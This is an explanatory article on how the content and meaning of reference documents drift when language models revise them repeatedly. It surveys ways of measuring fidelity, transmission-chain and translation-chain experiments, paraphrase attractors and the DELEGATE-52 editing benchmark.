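# Cumulative distortion when language models repeatedly revise shared reference documents

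## What is cumulative distortion, and how can it be measured?

A reference document is a text that many people or programs consult and treat as correct, such as an encyclopaedia article, a pump manual, or a specification that two engineering teams build against. People increasingly leave the revision of such texts to language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A revision is one change that produces a new version. The next revision starts from that version, and the person or model making it may never look at an earlier one. Cumulative distortion, or drift, is the unintended change in content or meaning that builds up over a sequence of revisions.

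### How a model revises a document

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To revise a document, it takes in the current version and an instruction such as "shorten this section", then computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in its output. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among these tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one; at higher temperatures, less likely wordings appear more often.

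This procedure does not copy text, even where the user wants a copy. That matters most in whole rewriting, where the model outputs the entire document again, including the parts that should not change. A paragraph nobody asked about stays intact only if the model happens to reproduce it exactly, so every sentence is at risk in every revision. In a targeted edit, the model supplies new wording for one named passage, and ordinary software inserts it without changing the rest. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents a string-replacement tool that lets the company's model Claude edit files this way. A targeted edit can still distort the passage it replaces.

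The product often determines whether a model edits specific passages or rewrites the whole document. OpenAI's *introducing canvas* describes training the model behind a 2024 writing interface to make targeted edits when the user had selected text and to favour rewrites otherwise. A user who typed a request without selecting anything would therefore tend to get the whole document rewritten.

### One sentence through four revisions

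In this invented example, an engineer writes a sentence for the specification of a temperature sensor. The sentence has a condition, a number, a source and a hedge (a word such as "may" that marks a claim as uncertain). Over the next year, four colleagues each ask a model for a small improvement.

| Version | Instruction | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | When the supply voltage drops below 4.5 V, the sensor may report readings up to 2 °C too high, according to the March bench test. |
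| 1 | Shorten the section | At low supply voltage the sensor may report readings up to 2 °C too high, according to the March bench test. |
| 2 | Make the style more direct | At low supply voltage the sensor reports readings up to 2 °C too high, according to the March bench test. |
| 3 | Remove repetition (the heading above reads "Low supply voltage") | The sensor reports readings up to 2 °C too high, according to the March bench test. |
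| 4 | Move accuracy figures to the summary page | The sensor is accurate to ±2 °C, according to the March bench test. |

The first revision deletes the 4.5 V threshold. The remaining text is true, but a technician can no longer tell from it when to distrust the sensor.

Version 2 also drops "may", so it shows certainty inflation, which means stating a claim more confidently than its source does. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a radiology report. The radiologist had named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. When a model was asked for a paraphrase, it stated that the disease was the cause.

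Version 3 is harmless as long as it stays under its heading. The fourth revision moves the sentence to another page and loses the condition, so a statement about the sensor at low voltage becomes a statement about the sensor in general. The same revision also turns a one-sided error (too high) into a two-sided tolerance. The change is easy to overlook because the figure 2 stays the same. Something similar happened when Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had a model repeatedly translate a news item into Thai and back. In the original, a wrecked car was worth £50,000. By the tenth pass, this had become a $50,000 fine for a bus.

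Finally, revision can leave a sentence with a citation that no longer supports it. In the example, the sentence still cites the March bench test, but that test covered only what happens at low voltage, so it doesn't support what the sentence now says. English Wikipedia's guideline on language models, quoted in Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*, warns editors that a model may go beyond the request and leave text that the cited sources don't support.

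An engineer who compared each version only with the previous one could reasonably have approved the first three, and might have approved the fourth if they were busy.

### Three problems that are easily confused with drift

Suppose that in the second revision the model had added, with no basis, that the sensor is waterproof. That is a fabrication, and the whole error appears in one revision. Even if later revisions copy it faithfully for years, the error does not grow. Or suppose the manufacturer changes a component and the threshold falls to 4.2 V. The engineer's original sentence is now wrong, although nobody has edited it. This is staleness, which is inaccuracy that arises when the world or the code changes and nobody updates the document.

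*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinctions in a conceptual paper about agents, models that use tools over many steps and, in this case, rewrite their own stored notes. It treats gradual distortion through repeated summarising, stored fabrications, and facts that were right but are now out of date as three separate failures. Distinguishing distortion from outdated facts matters in practice because updating facts requires more revisions, and every revision can add distortion.

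Model collapse is less closely related to cumulative distortion because it happens during training. According to Mohamed and colleagues' summary of the research, when developers train each new model on text produced by earlier ones, the rarer parts of the original human writing gradually disappear. Revising a manual involves no retraining, and applying one unchanged model repeatedly to its own output is enough to produce drift.

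### Measures of fidelity

Fidelity is the share of a document's original content that a later version still states correctly. No method measures it directly, and the available approximations fail in different cases.

The oldest measures compare words or characters. The standard scores ROUGE and BLEU count the words and word sequences that two texts share, while Levenshtein distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The distance between versions 1 and 2 above is only five characters in a sentence of more than a hundred, even though the claim has changed. A careful paraphrase that kept the condition, number and hedge but used entirely new words would score much worse.

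Embedding similarity avoids this particular weakness. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Lam and colleagues define drift in these terms:

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

Here M is the current text, K is a fixed record that serves as the truth, E is the embedding model, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Harmless rewording lowers the similarity only slightly, but unfortunately so may a wrong digit, because a long specification with one altered threshold still describes the same sensor.

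A program can split a text into atomic facts, which each make a single claim, and check them separately. FActScore does this against a trusted reference, using a language model as the checker. Mohamed and colleagues used the original document as the reference. FActScore splits the *later* version and measures the share of its facts that the reference supports, so a version that has lost nine out of ten facts can still get a perfect score if the remaining one is correct. Detecting deletions requires splitting the original and looking for each of its facts in the later version. Changes to hedges can also go undetected if the splitting step reduces "may report" to "reports" in both versions.

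Structured parsing replaces general-purpose comparison with a program written for one type of document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, built such programs for DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of repeated editing in 52 professional fields. Their recipe parser extracts the ingredients with quantities and units, the steps, and the tips, and weights agreement on these at 40, 40 and 20 percent. The score falls sharply if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but does not change if it becomes 0.2 kg or if the ingredients are reordered. These parsers take a lot of work to write, and they miss changes to anything they were not written to extract. An encyclopaedia article also offers much less to extract than a recipe does.

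The remaining method is a model judge, a language model that compares texts in place of a human. Belem and colleagues used one to measure certainty. They showed it a source and its rewrite without saying which was which, asked which expressed the main finding with more certainty, and then asked again with the order reversed. If the two answers conflicted, they counted a tie. They also compared the judge with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. The people agreed with one another only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's correlation with their consensus was 0.47, against 0.34 for the average individual. The judge is therefore a fair substitute for a typical reader and can be used to estimate how often certainty shifts across hundreds of sentences, but it is much less useful for settling a dispute about one sentence, where typical readers disagree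 anyway.

Laban and colleagues scored 9,851 edited documents with both their parsers and the generic methods. In the harder half of the sample, where the original and the result were of similar length, even the best generic method, GPT 5.4 as a judge, explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parser scores. Word overlap gave low scores to harmless rewording, while embeddings and model judges gave high scores to documents with serious errors. The comparison treats the parser scores as correct, but the same team wrote the parsers, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the parsers. The team did test that removing content lowered the parser scores in proportion, and it acknowledges that some gaps probably remain.

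The better temperature setting can depend on which kind of distortion is measured. Mohamed and colleagues found that lower temperatures slowed the loss of facts. Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty and found more distortion at temperature 0 than at the ordinary setting, most of it towards greater confidence. The studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a maintainer who tracked only facts might lower the temperature without noticing that hedges were disappearing.

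### What counts as evidence of accumulation

The original document is d₀, and the later versions are d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, each made from the one before. To show that distortion accumulates, a study has to follow several successive revisions and compare every version with d₀, using the same measure throughout. Comparing each version only with the previous one is not enough, because small changes can add up, as they did for the sensor, or cancel out. Experiments that meet this requirement include transmission chains, in which each participant receives only the previous participant's version, and the relays of DELEGATE-52, in which a model makes an edit, reverses it, and goes on to the next.

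Measuring cumulative distortion requires a long sequence of edits, because the error from a single edit doesn't reliably predict the total. Lam and colleagues give a theoretical upper bound, that if each update adds an error of at most ε, then T updates add at most T × ε. The bound depends on that assumption, and the total error in real sequences can be well below it. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase scientific findings five times over, most of the shift in certainty came with the first paraphrase, whereas in radiology sentences inflation kept growing.

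The relays of Laban and colleagues also show this. After one round trip (an edit plus its reversal), GPT 5 scored 91.5 out of 100 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1. If each further round trip had preserved the same proportion as the first, both models would have finished ten round trips at around 40. GPT 5 actually finished at 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1. The scores after one round trip did not predict the gap between the models, and compounding them overestimated the damage for both.

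Outside the laboratory, a living document is supposed to change. If the engineer runs a new test and corrects 4.5 V to 4.2 V, the document becomes more accurate but less faithful to d₀. The comparison therefore needs an approved baseline, a fixed version that someone has checked and accepted and that people deliberately replace when the facts change. According to Lam and colleagues, automatically distinguishing drift from a legitimate update is still an open problem.

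Much of the evidence about language models and writing does not meet the test. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays, in some cases with instructions to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was "perhaps" not ready for self-driving cars. The model dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition under which the country would be ready. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some of the rewriting, but the meaning clearly changed. That change came from a single revision, so the experiment cannot show whether a second would have moved the essay further, left it alone or moved it back.

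Counts of model-written text are even weaker evidence of cumulative distortion. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an estimate that models wrote 21 percent of the peer reviews at a large machine-learning conference in 2026, but a review that someone generates once and submits doesn't go through the repeated revisions in which distortion could accumulate.

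## What happens to a text passed through a chain of models?

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied drift by having people retell a story along a transmission chain, as in the game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) traces this method, also called serial reproduction, to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who introduced it in 1932.

Experiments with chains of people have shown which kinds of content survive retelling. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a paper on how to run such experiments, reports that people pass on negative events more reliably than positive ones, social information more than nonsocial, and details that fit a stereotype more than details that contradict it. Short chains are enough to reveal these preferences. An experiment in *From Storytelling to Facebook* placed 1,080 people in chains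 of three, the standard length.

A chain can also reveal a tendency too weak to notice in any one person. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which each participant learned a small invented language from the previous participant's output. The initial language varied unpredictably. Individual learners had only a slight tendency to regularise it, but over the chain the unpredictable variation disappeared.

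### Why the starting text stops mattering

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives a mathematical account of how languages change as one generation learns from another. The same reasoning applies to any chain in which each learner sees only what the previous one produced.

Each learner sees some data d (a set of sentences), infers a hypothesis h about the language behind them, and produces new sentences from that hypothesis. What a learner ends up believing therefore depends on the previous learner and on nobody earlier. A process with this property is a Markov chain, and a table of transition probabilities describes it completely. The probability that a learner arrives at language i when the previous learner had language j is

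q(i, j) = Σ_d P(i | d) × P(d | j)

The sum runs over every possible set of sentences. Each term is the chance that a speaker of j produces that set, times the chance that the learner infers i from it.

After enough steps, a Markov chain settles into a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that another step doesn't change. The starting point doesn't affect this distribution if the chain can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle through its states at fixed intervals.

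To find out what the stationary distribution is, Griffiths and Kalish assume that the learners are Bayesian. Such a learner begins with a prior, P(h), which gives the plausibility of each language before any evidence, and combines it with the data to get a posterior, P(h | d). Suppose the learner then picks a language at random in proportion to the posterior. If one learner's language follows the prior, that learner produces data d with probability P(d) = Σ_h P(d | h) × P(h). The next learner picks language h with probability Σ_d P(h | d) × P(d), which is just P(h) again. The prior reproduces itself, so it is the stationary distribution. In the long run, the chain's output reflects what the learners expected before they had heard anything, and the original sentences have no influence left. (If learners always choose the single most probable language instead, the outcome is more complicated,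 and depends on how much information passes at each step as well as on the prior.)

With only two states, the arithmetic is short enough to try on a document. Suppose that a model asked to tidy a paragraph changes British spelling to American 5 percent of the time, and American to British 1 percent of the time. These numbers are invented. The long-run probability of American spelling is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) = 83 percent

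whichever spelling the paragraph started with. The remaining distance from that figure shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.94 with every revision. A British paragraph has a 5 percent chance of having turned American after one revision, 38 percent after ten, and 80 percent after fifty. Someone who tested only one revision would conclude, correctly, that the model nearly always leaves the spelling alone.

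Deletion is different because a model that sees only the current text cannot restore a missing figure except by a lucky guess. Deletion is what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, a state that the chain enters and never leaves. If each revision had a constant 1 percent chance of dropping a given figure, the figure would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred revisions and would be certain to disappear eventually.

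A language model rewriting a page is not a Bayesian learner in this sense, and Perez and colleagues chose not to assume that models have priors in the way people do. The Markov part of the argument still applies whenever a model with a fixed instruction is given only the latest version. It is a reason to expect different starting texts to become more alike over repeated rewrites, but it can't be used to predict what they will become.

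### Which details survive a summary

The earliest of the experiments with models follows the human method most closely. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT (the 9 January 2023 version) material from five earlier studies of people. Their prompt asked for a shorter summary and allowed the model to omit information. They fed each summary back with the same prompt, for three steps in all, and ran five such chains per study. They then measured the proportion of the original details that remained.

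The model favored the same kinds of details as people do. It kept negative details more often than positive ones, by about 12 percentage points, and social details more often than nonsocial ones, by about 32. The advantage for stereotypical details was about 6 points. The largest gap, about 52 points, came from a consumer report on a running shoe. Statements about threats, such as a warning that the straps could cause sprained ankles, outlasted statements like the one saying the fabric may smell if nobody cleans it. In a pump manual, this bias might help by keeping the safety warnings longest, but the routine operating details would be lost early.

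The summaries also changed the meaning of some details. In one story, a man takes an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. The model mostly resolved ambiguities like this negatively, and a later reader of the summary would not know that the original was ambiguous.

Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the next two largely repeated it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what a model selects, but weak evidence that distortion accumulates. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that a single summary would have been enough to show the biases. The prompt also required the model to leave out information, which correcting the grammar of a manual does not.

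### Attractors

Perez and colleagues ran longer chains, passing 20 human-written texts through 50 steps, five times each, with six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and two models from the French company Mistral. In some chains, the instruction at every step was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. In others, it was to continue the text or to write a new one inspired by it.

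They were looking for attractors, forms towards which repeated rewriting pulls different starting texts, and they defined these with a straight line. For a property such as length, they fitted

value after 50 steps = I + s × value at the start

where I and s are constants. If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed value, I / (1 − s), which is the attractor's position. For s between 0 and 1, its strength is 1 − s. Say that I is 800 characters and s is 0.2. A text of 2,000 characters then ends at 1,200 and one of 500 ends at 900. Both are heading for 1,000, and the strength is 0.8. With s at 0 every text would end at the same length, and with s at 1 there would be no pull at all.

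Each of the 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but any slope below 1 counts, however weak the pull, so the differences in strength are more informative. Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction. Rephrasing, the task closest to ordinary document revision, produced the weakest and was therefore the safest. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to almost zero. Under rephrasing, the distribution of positive and negative texts changed little.

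The direction of change also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and the larger Mistral model made them longer. The result of a single step often did not predict the results of later steps well. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral's smaller model produced less toxic output than the smaller Llama at the first step, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic.

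These results don't show whether the texts stayed accurate. The four properties measured were toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and a dosage table could keep the same value on all four even if every dose in it became wrong.

### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4o, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. Each version came to resemble the one two steps earlier, rather than moving steadily further from the original wording.

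One of the paraphrased sentences is about the filibuster, the delaying tactic in the US Senate. In the original, the filibuster stops 51 senators "from steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh paraphrase, it is a "safeguard" against those senators "dominating the minority". The eighth changes this to a "protection" against them "overpowering the minority", and the ninth returns to "safeguard" and "dominating".

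To measure the alternation, Wang and colleagues computed

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the i-th version and d is the Levenshtein distance from the previous section, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perfect alternation scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and the larger Llama 3 model had one of the weaker cycles at 0.60.

The cycle probably arises because a paraphrase must differ from its input. If B is the model's most likely paraphrase of A, then A is usually a very likely paraphrase of B, so the model goes back to it. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this explanation by showing the model the previous version as well, and requiring the new one to differ from both. The texts then rotated among three versions. (Such a rhythm is what the convergence result of Griffiths and Kalish has to exclude.)

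The pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues alternated between four models and when they picked one of four paraphrasing prompts at random. It also persisted as they raised the temperature, until the output stopped making sense. It appeared in other tasks on whole paragraphs too, with scores of 0.86 for polishing and 0.87 for translating back and forth. In another test, they replaced 5 percent of the text with synonyms after each step, and the score fell only from 0.77 to 0.73.

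The standard set-up encouraged repetition because at each step the program generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. Choosing at random among several candidates weakened the cycle. Ordinary editing software usually shows a user one sampled answer, so real revisions may alternate less regularly.

A reference document that cycles between two wordings has more or less stopped losing content, and the models with stronger cycles also tended to preserve more of the meaning. But the first few paraphrases change the text before the cycle begins, and those changes can persist. In the filibuster example, "the opposition" became "the minority" and stayed that way. This does little harm in a sentence about the Senate, but a contract might define the two words differently.

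### One hundred translations

Mohamed and colleagues measured what happens to the facts in a text, which the findings on attractors in tone and wording leave open. They took 150 short documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024) and had a model translate each one from English into another language and back 100 times. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have eight and seven billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and were small even when the experiment ran.

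The news item about the wrecked car, which had already become a story about a bus by the tenth pass, kept changing:

| Passes through Thai | What the English text reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver receives a fine after slabs fall off the lorry on a bend and write off a passing car worth £50,000. |
| 2 | A single stone slab falls and damages a car worth up to £50,000. |
| 10 | A bus receives a $50,000 fine after a large rock falls from it and forces cars off the road. |
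| 50 | A bus receives $50,000 in compensation after a large rock strikes it while it changes lanes. There is an explosion. |
| 100 | A small car receives the $50,000 in compensation after colliding with the rock. There is still an explosion. |

In the second version, the car is no longer a write-off and its exact value has become a maximum, though the text looks like an acceptable translation. Between the tenth and fiftieth passes, the offender becomes the victim. Each text still reads like a news item about an accident, so a reader without the original would have trouble telling which parts to doubt. The number 50,000 remains through all 100 passes, but it refers first to a car, then to a fine and then to a payment.

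FActScore, the share of a version's claims that the original supports, fell fastest through Thai. On the news articles, Mohamed and colleagues calculated an average rate of decline for Llama of 0.018 through Thai and 0.004 through French. Mistral's rates were 0.038 and 0.007. German and Dutch were close to French, and Vietnamese and Chinese were in between. The researchers suggest that the models had seen less training text in the languages with faster declines. These averages are only useful for comparing languages. They can't be constant losses per pass, because FActScore runs from 0 to 1 and 100 passes at 0.038 would subtract 3.8.

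In a harsher test, each pass took the text through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning it to English. FActScore fell to 0.054 after ten passes (fifty translations) and 0.04 after a hundred, meaning that the original supported only about one in twenty-five claims in the final texts. Omissions don't lower this score, so the final texts were full of wrong statements. The plateau after the tenth pass isn't reassuring, because the score was already close to zero.

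Adding a second model did not work as a check on the first. When Llama and Mistral took turns at random, the French chains were slightly worse than with either model alone. The Thai chains were better than with Mistral alone but worse than with Llama alone.

In the test most relevant to manuals and wikis, models rephrased 30 news articles 100 times without translating them, under an instruction to preserve the full meaning. Facts disappeared more steadily than wording did, and the loss had not clearly levelled off by the end. This is direct evidence of errors still accumulating late in a chain. However, the sample was small, and tighter prompts and lower temperatures reduced the damage in the translation chains.

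### One hundred summaries

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran each chain 100 times. Their main text was an invented 195-word news article about a city renovating three libraries, in which they marked 26 details. At each of a chain's 100 steps, the model received the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

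On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, in a text of about 50 words. Two thirds of the details were gone within 20 steps, and the number barely changed after that. The name of the city survived in every chain, and the council's 6–3 vote survived in 30 percent of them. Percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared fastest, with half of them gone within one to three steps.

A constant risk of deletion, as in the 1 percent example above, would produce neither the steep start nor the plateau. The risk evidently depends on what else is in the text. Another experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara supports this. They wrote texts containing two strong and two weak arguments about a policy. When the arguments shared a text, the strong ones kept 25 percent of their key terms and the weak ones 14 percent, but the difference mostly vanished when each argument went through the chain separately. The environmental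 case for denser housing, for instance, kept 34 percent of its terms on its own and 14 percent alongside the other arguments. In a manual, this would put a minor exception at greater risk when it appears beside a prominent rule than when it has its own section.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chain deletes information without replacing it. The endpoint texts they print only partly support this. The original article says that a parks project in 2019 went 40 percent over budget, but the final version says that the library project itself risks overruns of up to 40 percent. That detail would count as preserved in a search for "40%". The final version also puts the start of work in January 2024, although the original gives no start year and describes a two-year project ending in September 2026.

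A short post about a job move changed more. Its writer was leaving an employer on 15 March to work in Seattle. In the final text, the new job starts on 15 March, and the writer is looking for housing near the light rail line in one of three named areas. The original doesn't mention housing. A count of surviving details can miss such inventions, though these single printed examples can't show how common they were.

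Another text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data, each introduced as a perspective that some people hold. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived (0.91). Frameworks, numbered lists and instructions about what to balance replaced the others. The views disappeared mostly in the first 20 steps, but the framework language kept increasing over the whole chain. This would badly damage an encyclopaedia article on a disputed subject, which has to report who holds which view.

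### What human readers notice

At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to present the information to a human reader. They then recruited about 200 people for each type of text and showed them either the original or the model's final version.

Readers of the original library article answered 81 percent of four factual questions correctly, against 42 percent for readers of the transmitted version. The second group did well on the questions about the project's cost and public support, but only 2 percent knew how many jobs it would create and 1 percent could name the councilman who objected. The short text they read contained neither fact, and for the jobs question the accurate answer "this information was not provided" counted as wrong. The 42 percent is therefore best read as the share of the information that reached readers, not as a measure of their memory.

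People noticed some of the damage. They rated the shortened article as less adequate for forming an opinion (2.86 on a seven-point scale, against 3.49). Another text, about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, had shrunk to two sentences naming a "four-pillar framework". People rated its fairness to both sides at 4.46, against 6.46 for the original.

In one case, readers found the transmitted versions more credible than the originals. Ghafouri and Ferrara had written texts about artificial sweeteners that differed in how certain they sounded, and credibility ratings rose by 0.6 points for a hedged text and 0.9 points for an assertive one. Both originals were deliberately extreme. The hedged text called it "perhaps theoretically possible" to see sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", and the assertive text called their effect on weight an "irrefutable fact", so almost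 any rewrite would have sounded more sensible. The result shows that readers may trust a distorted text, but not that they would trust a distorted version of a well-written manual more than the manual itself.

### How much of this applies to wikis

Most of these chains ran on models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest model used was Gemini 3.0 Flash, so the loss rates should not be read as estimates for the models of late 2026. Some of the errors, such as turning a lorry into a bus on the way through Thai, look like mistakes a better translator would avoid. Even among the older models, though, larger size did not consistently weaken these effects. The larger Llama 3 had a weaker pull towards attractors and a weaker paraphrase cycle than the smaller one, but the largest of Alibaba's Qwen models had a particularly strong cycle. Other losses come from the instruction. A model that shares only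 "the important parts" is doing what the prompt asks, and there is no obvious reason why a more capable one would keep the councilman.

The larger difference is that every step in a chain replaces the whole text and discards the previous version, while a wiki keeps its old versions and citations, and most edits change only one passage. If an article has 50 paragraphs and each of 100 edits rewrites one of them, the average paragraph is rewritten twice. The first few steps of a chain are therefore more relevant to a wiki than the later ones, and they are often the most damaging. In Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains, most of the change came at the first step, and the hedges in the library article had a half-life of about one step.

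Local editing also makes the plateaus harder to rely on. Each chain levelled off while repeating one instruction, but successive editors of a wiki page ask for different things. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains suggest that a new instruction can change the tone of a text that had been stable. A model judge rated a post expressing anxiety about a new job as still mainly anxious in 96 percent of chains after 100 steps. The single step that then asked for a version for a human reader reduced the figure to 27 percent, and most of the posts now sounded hopeful. It is less clear whether facts are as sensitive to a change of instruction, since the same step barely changed the number of surviving details in the library article. A wiki page that has been stable through ten rounds of copy-editing could still lose content the first time someone asks for a version for beginners.

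Revision history and citations also weaken the mathematical argument, but only if someone uses them. The drift towards a learner's expectations follows from each learner seeing only the last output. If an editor opens the cited source, or gives it to the model along with the paragraph, the original evidence is back in use and the conclusion no longer follows. But an editor who pastes in only the current paragraph and asks for a clearer one recreates the conditions of the chain, even though the earlier versions are easy to open.

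Stored versions make the losses reversible. In the library chains, the final step recovered almost nothing, because the model had only the fifty words to work from. A wiki editor could restore the councilman's objection from the page history in a minute, but would first have to know or suspect that the article had once mentioned it.

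## How much does a document lose over twenty or a hundred edits?

The transmission chains mostly repeated one instruction, far more often than anyone would in practice. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Laban and colleagues published in April 2026, is closer to office work. A model receives a professional document and makes a series of different edits to it, twenty in the main experiment and a hundred in a longer one.

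Its 52 fields range from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Each has about six work environments, for a total of 310. An environment consists of a real document, usually from the code-sharing site GitHub, and five to ten editing tasks. The documents are between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long, or a few pages. Laban and colleagues came up with the tasks by imagining who might use each document and what they might want done to it. For an accounting ledger, they imagined an auditor, a grant writer and a board treasurer.

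### A ledger's round trip

In one task, the model is told to split a ledger, a list of an organisation's transactions, into separate files by expense category. It is then given the reverse instruction, to merge the files into a single ledger. A perfect editor would finish this round trip with the original document. Some edits would normally destroy information. For example, sorting a document loses its original order, so the model may be told to record that order in an extra file.

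The two halves run in separate sessions. In the second session, the model has the category files but no access to the original ledger or to anything it did in the first. Laban told VentureBeat (*Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*) that the models don't know whether a step is the edit or its reversal. A model that expected the reversal could get a perfect score by leaving the ledger unchanged.

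Suppose the ledger includes a payment of £40 for printer ink. If the model leaves this payment out of every category file, the second session cannot recover it. If the model copies the amount as £400, the merged ledger will contain the wrong amount. But if it puts the correct entry into the wrong category file, merging may well return the entry to its proper place, and the round trip then receives a full score even though the split was wrong. The score is therefore a better measure of how much content survives the editing than of how well the model did each edit.

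After the merge, a program parses the new ledger and compares its transactions with those in the original. The merged ledger, including any errors, then becomes the starting point for a different round trip. Ten of these make a relay of 20 interactions. In the notation of the first section, with dₙ now standing for the document after n round trips,

score after n round trips = 100 × sim(d₀, dₙ)

where sim is the comparison program for that field, which gives 1 for a perfect match.

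In the main experiment, the models made each edit by rewriting the whole document. They also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which were on a related topic but irrelevant to the task.

Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual steps. It judged that the models had attempted the task at least partly in 93.8 percent of them, so the low scores probably aren't mainly the result of models ignoring instructions. In about one step in six, the model did only part of the task. A half-finished edit is usually easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models did.

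### Scores after twenty interactions

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 19 models, averaging 80.9 after 20 interactions. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 73.1 and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5. These three lost about a quarter of the content on average, while the average loss across all the models was about half. The oldest OpenAI model in the test, a version of GPT 4o from November 2024, scored 14.7.

Scores differed widely between fields, which the averages don't show. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for unsupervised work in a field if it scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only field in which most models reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. Fiction, earnings statements and recipes were among the difficult fields.

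To find out what makes a document difficult, the researchers looked at single round trips by GPT 5.2. Science and engineering files averaged 97.3, and everyday documents such as calendars averaged 89.9. Repetitive documents scored above average, and documents with many function words, such as "the" and "of", scored below it. Both effects were small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Each field also has its own parser, so some of the difference between fields may come from how strictly the parsers score. Still, an encyclopaedia article is more like the low-scoring documents than like Python code.

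Scores also depended on the type of edit. Splitting, merging and classifying lowered them, while local changes to the text were safer. Tasks that needed one kind of operation averaged 94.0, while those that combined five averaged 82.6. The ledger task combines splitting with classification, so it is one of the harder kinds.

Illustrations in manuals may be at greater risk of distortion than the text. In a small experiment with six photographs and nine image-editing models, no model scored above 31 after 20 interactions. But some edits, such as giving a landscape autumn colours and then changing it back to spring, required the model to guess the original colours. The scoring also compared pixels and colours, so these scores can't be compared with the scores for text.

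### Critical failures

GPT 5.4's score of 71.5 suggests a document that has lost just over a quarter of its content, though probably few of its documents looked like that. When Laban and colleagues examined individual relays, they found that most round trips did almost no damage and a few did a great deal. They defined a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

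| Model | Average score after 20 interactions | Relays with at least one critical failure | Average points lost to critical failures in those relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 38% | 50 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 73.1 | 50% | 54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 55% | 48 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 61% | 54 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 61% | 61 |
| GPT 5 | 48.3 | 72% | 71 |
| GPT 4o | 14.7 | 96% | 93 |

I calculated the last column from the published figures by dividing the average loss from critical failures across all relays by the share of relays that had one. It counts only the drops, and scores occasionally rose again afterwards, so the final losses were slightly smaller.

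The top four models differ little in this column. Gemini leads because fewer of its relays had a critical failure, and the relays that did have one lost about as much as GPT 5.4's. Smaller errors together took off only about 3 points per relay for Gemini and 6 for GPT 5.4.

Laban and colleagues say in summary that critical failures account for about 80 percent of the loss, but their figures for individual models range from 81 percent for GPT 5.4 to 97 percent for the weakest model.

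In DELEGATE-52, repeated editing mostly increases the chance that something has gone badly wrong at some point, whereas in the translation chains a news story changed a little with almost every pass. The share of GPT 5.4's relays that had included a critical failure rose from 14 percent after one round trip to 43 percent after five and 55 percent after ten. The damage usually stays because the next session receives only the damaged version. Someone who found the first three edits perfect would have learned rather little about the next seven.

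### Deletion and corruption

Lost points can mean that content is missing or that it is still there but wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two in 38 of the fields by counting elements such as ingredients or ledger entries. Suppose a ledger with 100 entries comes back with 90, and the parser gives it a score of 70. Of the 30 lost points, 10 count as deletion because ten entries are missing, and the other 20 count as corruption.

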